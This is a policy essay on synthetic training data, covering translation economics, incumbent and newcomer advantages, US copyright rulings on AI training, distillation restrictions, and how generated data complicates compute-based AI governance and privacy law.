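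Translation can supply far more text, and it takes little compute. A 10-billion-parameter model could translate 100 billion tokens of English with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A hundred H100s running at 10% of their peak speed would finish in about five days.

Making the translations good is harder. A model must learn a language before it can translate into it, and models do this worst for the languages that need the most help. Checking the translations is also difficult, because an automatic judge has probably seen little of the language either. Nvidia had people review a sample of its Indian-language translations, but many languages have far fewer speakers available to do this.

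Translated web pages also describe the world of the people who wrote the originals. A model trained on them could explain American tax forms in fluent Yoruba and still contain little information about land disputes in a Yoruba-speaking town. Someone has to collect what local people write and record what they say to fill that gap.

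## Who controls the inputs when models make the data?

If generated data can replace collected data, it should help companies with little data compete, but it may also help those that already have a lot. Tucker and colleagues found in 2020 that when a system needs less data, newcomers can reach a level of performance that used to be beyond them, which is called the access effect. Companies with plenty of data also get better results from what they have, and this performance effect can help incumbents more than the access effect helps newcomers.

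### A newcomer and an incumbent

Suppose a system's error rate is 1/√d, where d is its number of training examples. A newcomer has 100 examples and an incumbent has 10,000. The table gives each system's success rate, p, and the average number of tasks it completes before a mistake, which is p/(1 − p).

| Situation | Newcomer's success rate | Newcomer's tasks before a mistake | Incumbent's success rate | Incumbent's tasks before a mistake |
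|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 90% | 9 | 99% | 99 |
| Each example becomes worth 100 | 99% | 99 | 99.9% | 999 |
| Both get 9,900 free examples | 99% | 99 | 99.3% | 140 |
| Each generates what it can afford | 96.8% | 31 | 99.7% | 315 |

When each example becomes as useful as 100, the newcomer reaches the incumbent's old level. Its success rate rises by 9 points and the incumbent's by only 0.9, but the incumbent's system can now do an average of 999 tasks before a mistake. If customers want a system that averages 500, only the incumbent can sell them one. Tucker and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of such a threshold. The incumbent probably has more customers too, so the same improvement earns it more money. In a market where the best system takes nearly all the sales, the newcomer gains nothing, because the incumbent is still ahead.

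Free examples, such as those from a public simulator, help the newcomer far more. But Tucker and colleagues left the cost of computing out of their model. In the last row, the newcomer can afford to generate 900 examples and the incumbent 90,000. The newcomer does better than before, but the incumbent's lead in compute keeps it as far ahead as its lead in data did. Whether synthetic data helps newcomers catch up therefore depends largely on whether they can copy it or have to generate it themselves.

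### Publishers and authors

Publishers' control over their text depends on copyright and on their ability to keep crawlers out. In the United States, developers usually defend unlicensed training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. As of November 2026, courts had not settled whether training qualifies, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

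Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that other authors might win by showing that a flood of machine-written books would crowd out theirs, an argument known as market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in those cases. The US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training uses may be fair and others not.

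Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, about what it spent on compute in an average month in the first half of 2026. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The court approved it in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). It covers past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

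In a larger dispute pending in New York, *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The Justice Department has told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, answers that a market for training licences already exists and that unlicensed copying harms it.

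Some publishers sell licences. In 2025, *The New York Times* agreed to license its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, and Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio and licensed its recordings to the company. Others try to keep crawlers out by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that these files fully restricted about 5% of the text in the C4 web collection and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for access.

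Blocking protects only pages that developers haven't already copied, and developers can get more from their old copies by rewriting them. Rewriting also takes very little compute. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter on one H100, running at 10% of peak speed, could write about 50 million tokens an hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, ten rewrites of a 130,000-token book would cost less than 10 cents. By comparison, the Anthropic settlement came to $3,000 for a book, or about $23,000 per million tokens at that length. An ordinary licence might be much cheaper than a settlement over piracy, but a developer that has paid for one book still has a strong reason to rewrite it before buying another.

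Synthetic text also reduces what an additional work is worth. Suppose it makes a developer's collection worth five times as much as before. Under the Chinchilla law, with b = 0.366, the benefit of one more source token falls to:

5^(−0.366) ≈ 55% of its old value, if rewriting makes every source token worth five

5^(−1.366) ≈ 11% of its old value, if the extra data needs no source text

Tucker and colleagues expected the benefit of another example to rise in the first case, because each example does more, but here diminishing returns outweigh that effect. The calculation covers only the quantity of text, so a newspaper that reports something nobody else has recorded loses much less bargaining power than a site that repeats common knowledge.

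### Does rewriting a work change the legal position?

The closest US precedent involves training text that people wrote. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross wanted to train it on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused to license the database, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Ross instead had a contractor write about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion.

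In September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. It was the first US appeals court to rule on the defence in an AI training case (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The court found that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. For each, the trial judge had found the memo question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the underlying opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

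Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court instead considered the finished product's purpose and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the court held that convenience doesn't justify copying. Ross also didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, which matters to any developer that buys rewritten text from a data company.

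The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but lawyers expect the parties in pending cases to test how widely its reasoning applies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling suggests that training a model on a restated version of a work, rather than the original, is not a defence in itself. Model-written text may still differ from Ross's memos in what it copies. Copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts, so a table of dates drawn from a news article may copy nothing protected. But the rewriting model needs a copy of the article, and the developer still has to justify making that copy.

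Lee (2025) argues in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* that synthetic data could help developers avoid infringement. The argument is most convincing for data that needs no protected source, such as the output of a driving simulator. Rewriting articles may mainly make infringement harder to prove. Thomson Reuters could compare the memos with its headnotes, but a publisher would struggle to trace a mathematical word problem to one of its articles. A model trained on rewrites is also less likely to reproduce the original wording, which publishers often use as proof of copying.

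### Platforms, private records and experts

Lee describes the data held by companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google as a "moat" that keeps newcomers out. Synthetic data weakens this advantage where it came only from having a large volume of ordinary text or images. But Amazon, Google and Meta also own much of the world's AI compute, so they can generate data in-house and combine it with data from their users. A small platform with user data but few chips has more to lose.

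Users may not get more privacy from the change. A platform that gains less from each new record has less reason to build new collection systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it has already paid for its existing ones and will probably keep using them. A better model can also infer more from each record, for example that a user is pregnant. The platform may then be less willing to delete the records it already has.

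Companies with private records are in a stronger position, because a model cannot generate a bank's default rates or a hospital's treatment results from public text. They could train a generator on their records and sell artificial ones, which might protect customers' identities better than selling the originals. But anyone who gets the artificial records can copy them at almost no cost, so unless contracts prevent resale, the first buyer could undercut the company's later sales.

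Synthetic data currently makes expert work more valuable. Tucker and colleagues predicted in 2020 that if systems learned more from each example, developers might pay doctors and lawyers to label data. AI companies now pay for expert work on a large scale, and a model can practice thousands of times in a single well-made environment. Once models surpass experts, expert demonstrations may lose this added value, but the tasks experts write may keep it longer. Forethought notes that experts already build environments in which models learn to do better than people. It expects AI companies to need the least outside help with AI research, because they can watch their own models do the work and fix what goes wrong.

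### Owners of strong models

A strong model is valuable partly because its answers can train other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that they may train on other people's published text without permission.

The restrictions on outputs are contracts, so they bind only those who agree to them. If a customer posts a model's answers on a public website, a developer that collects them may never have accepted the terms. Copyright gives the model's owner little help, because US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. The owner would also have difficulty proving where a rival's training text came from. A model may imitate Claude because its developer collected Claude's answers on purpose, or because people had posted many of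 those answers online.

Owners therefore rely heavily on technical measures, such as closing suspicious accounts, limiting use and hiding a model's full reasoning. These can slow rivals, as the reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest, but they also inconvenience honest customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this control further. A developer running one on its own chips doesn't need an account that the model's owner could close. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation. Meta's early Llama licences banned using the outputs to improve other language models, but its licences since 2024 have allowed it if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

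The owners of the best models have more control over some kinds of synthetic data than others. A small open model is enough to rewrite web pages, but the best closed models have an advantage on hard problems, where a weaker model might need a thousand attempts to find one correct answer. That advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a comparable open model.

### Does a shift to compute make AI easier to govern?

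Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms, because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. They describe four useful properties. Data generation weakens some of them:

| Property of compute | Why it helps a regulator | What data generation changes |
|---|---|---|
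| Detectable | A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power | Developers can spread generation over many sites, where it looks much like serving customers |
| Excludable | A government can stop someone from getting chips | It can't easily stop them from copying text that someone else's chips produced |
| Quantifiable | Companies can measure and report their FLOP | A rule has to specify whether generation counts |
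| Concentrated supply | A few companies control key steps in making chips | Nothing |

Because of these properties, governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of AI chips, or require approval from several parties for a risky run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

The choice of what to count can decide whether a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the law's introductory text includes synthetic data generation in the total. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, 8 trillion of them written by a rewriter of the same size:

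training: 6 × 10^11 × 12 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

rewriting: 4 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is just over the threshold, but training alone is well under it. If the developer downloads the same 8 trillion tokens from another company, it uses only 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP itself, even though the resulting model is identical.

Distillation creates a bigger gap because a small model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop in its teacher. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* that this weakens the connection between a model's training compute and its abilities. Regulators would have to consider the teacher as well as the student.

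Small specialized models are also hard to control by restricting compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls to protect privacy, and they accept that some dangerous systems may need little compute. Lower data requirements make this problem worse because they also help malicious users. Tucker and colleagues cite a system that could make a convincing fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames. But defenders also gain better tools, so the overall effect depends on which side improves faster.

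A shift from data to compute as the limit on AI progress makes it easier to see who can build the largest models, but not what those models learned from. Rules on collecting data usually apply to whoever collects it. Thakur and Hausenloy point out that one developer may generate, process and train on synthetic data, leaving no outside supplier for a regulator to inspect.

When a patient's hospital record helps train a generator of artificial medical records, European privacy law can give the patient a right to have the original deleted, but the law doesn't cover truly anonymous information. If the generator memorized unusual details, they may survive in records that no longer carry the patient's name. Similarly, a publisher may block a crawler from its authors' articles today, but a model that rewrites text can still draw on them if it trained on them years ago. Consent, deletion and payment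 all depend on knowing whose data a developer used, and each round of generation makes that harder to find out.

Errors and bias are also harder to trace. Lee cites research in which a popular image generator favoured white men because of biases in its training data. Thakur and Hausenloy add that someone could mass-produce misleading text to influence other developers' models. A widely used open dataset could spread these problems to many models. Lee proposes that law and policy encourage developers to disclose their synthetic data and how they made it. These records could restore some of what regulators lose, if they stay with a dataset when another company reuses it.

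### Does control concentrate or spread?

Synthetic data may spread control more widely because it is so cheap to copy that one producer willing to share it can supply every newcomer. Nvidia has a commercial reason to share, because cheaper training data lets more customers use its chips. Lee expects synthetic data to help start-ups compete with companies that hold large stores of data. He wants many independent suppliers so that they can check each other's work and keep prices down.

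The case for concentration is that the most useful data goes out of date as models improve. A leading developer has to keep generating harder problems, and it has no reason to share them while they give it an advantage. It can also pay for more failed attempts than a smaller rival and earn more from each improvement. Smaller companies can rent chips, but large ones can outbid them when chips are scarce.

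Control can spread and concentrate at the same time. Newcomers can use open models and shared data to match what the leaders could do a year earlier, while fewer companies can afford to compete for the lead. Either way, authors and publishers lose bargaining power, except over new information and writing that is hard to replace. The spread of control is easier to reverse than the concentration, because it depends on companies continuing to release strong models and good datasets. Those already released will remain available but become less useful as the best models improve.

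A more concentrated industry would be easier to regulate, since a government would have fewer companies to watch. But Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. A government that could decide who gets chips would also have much control over who can make synthetic data.
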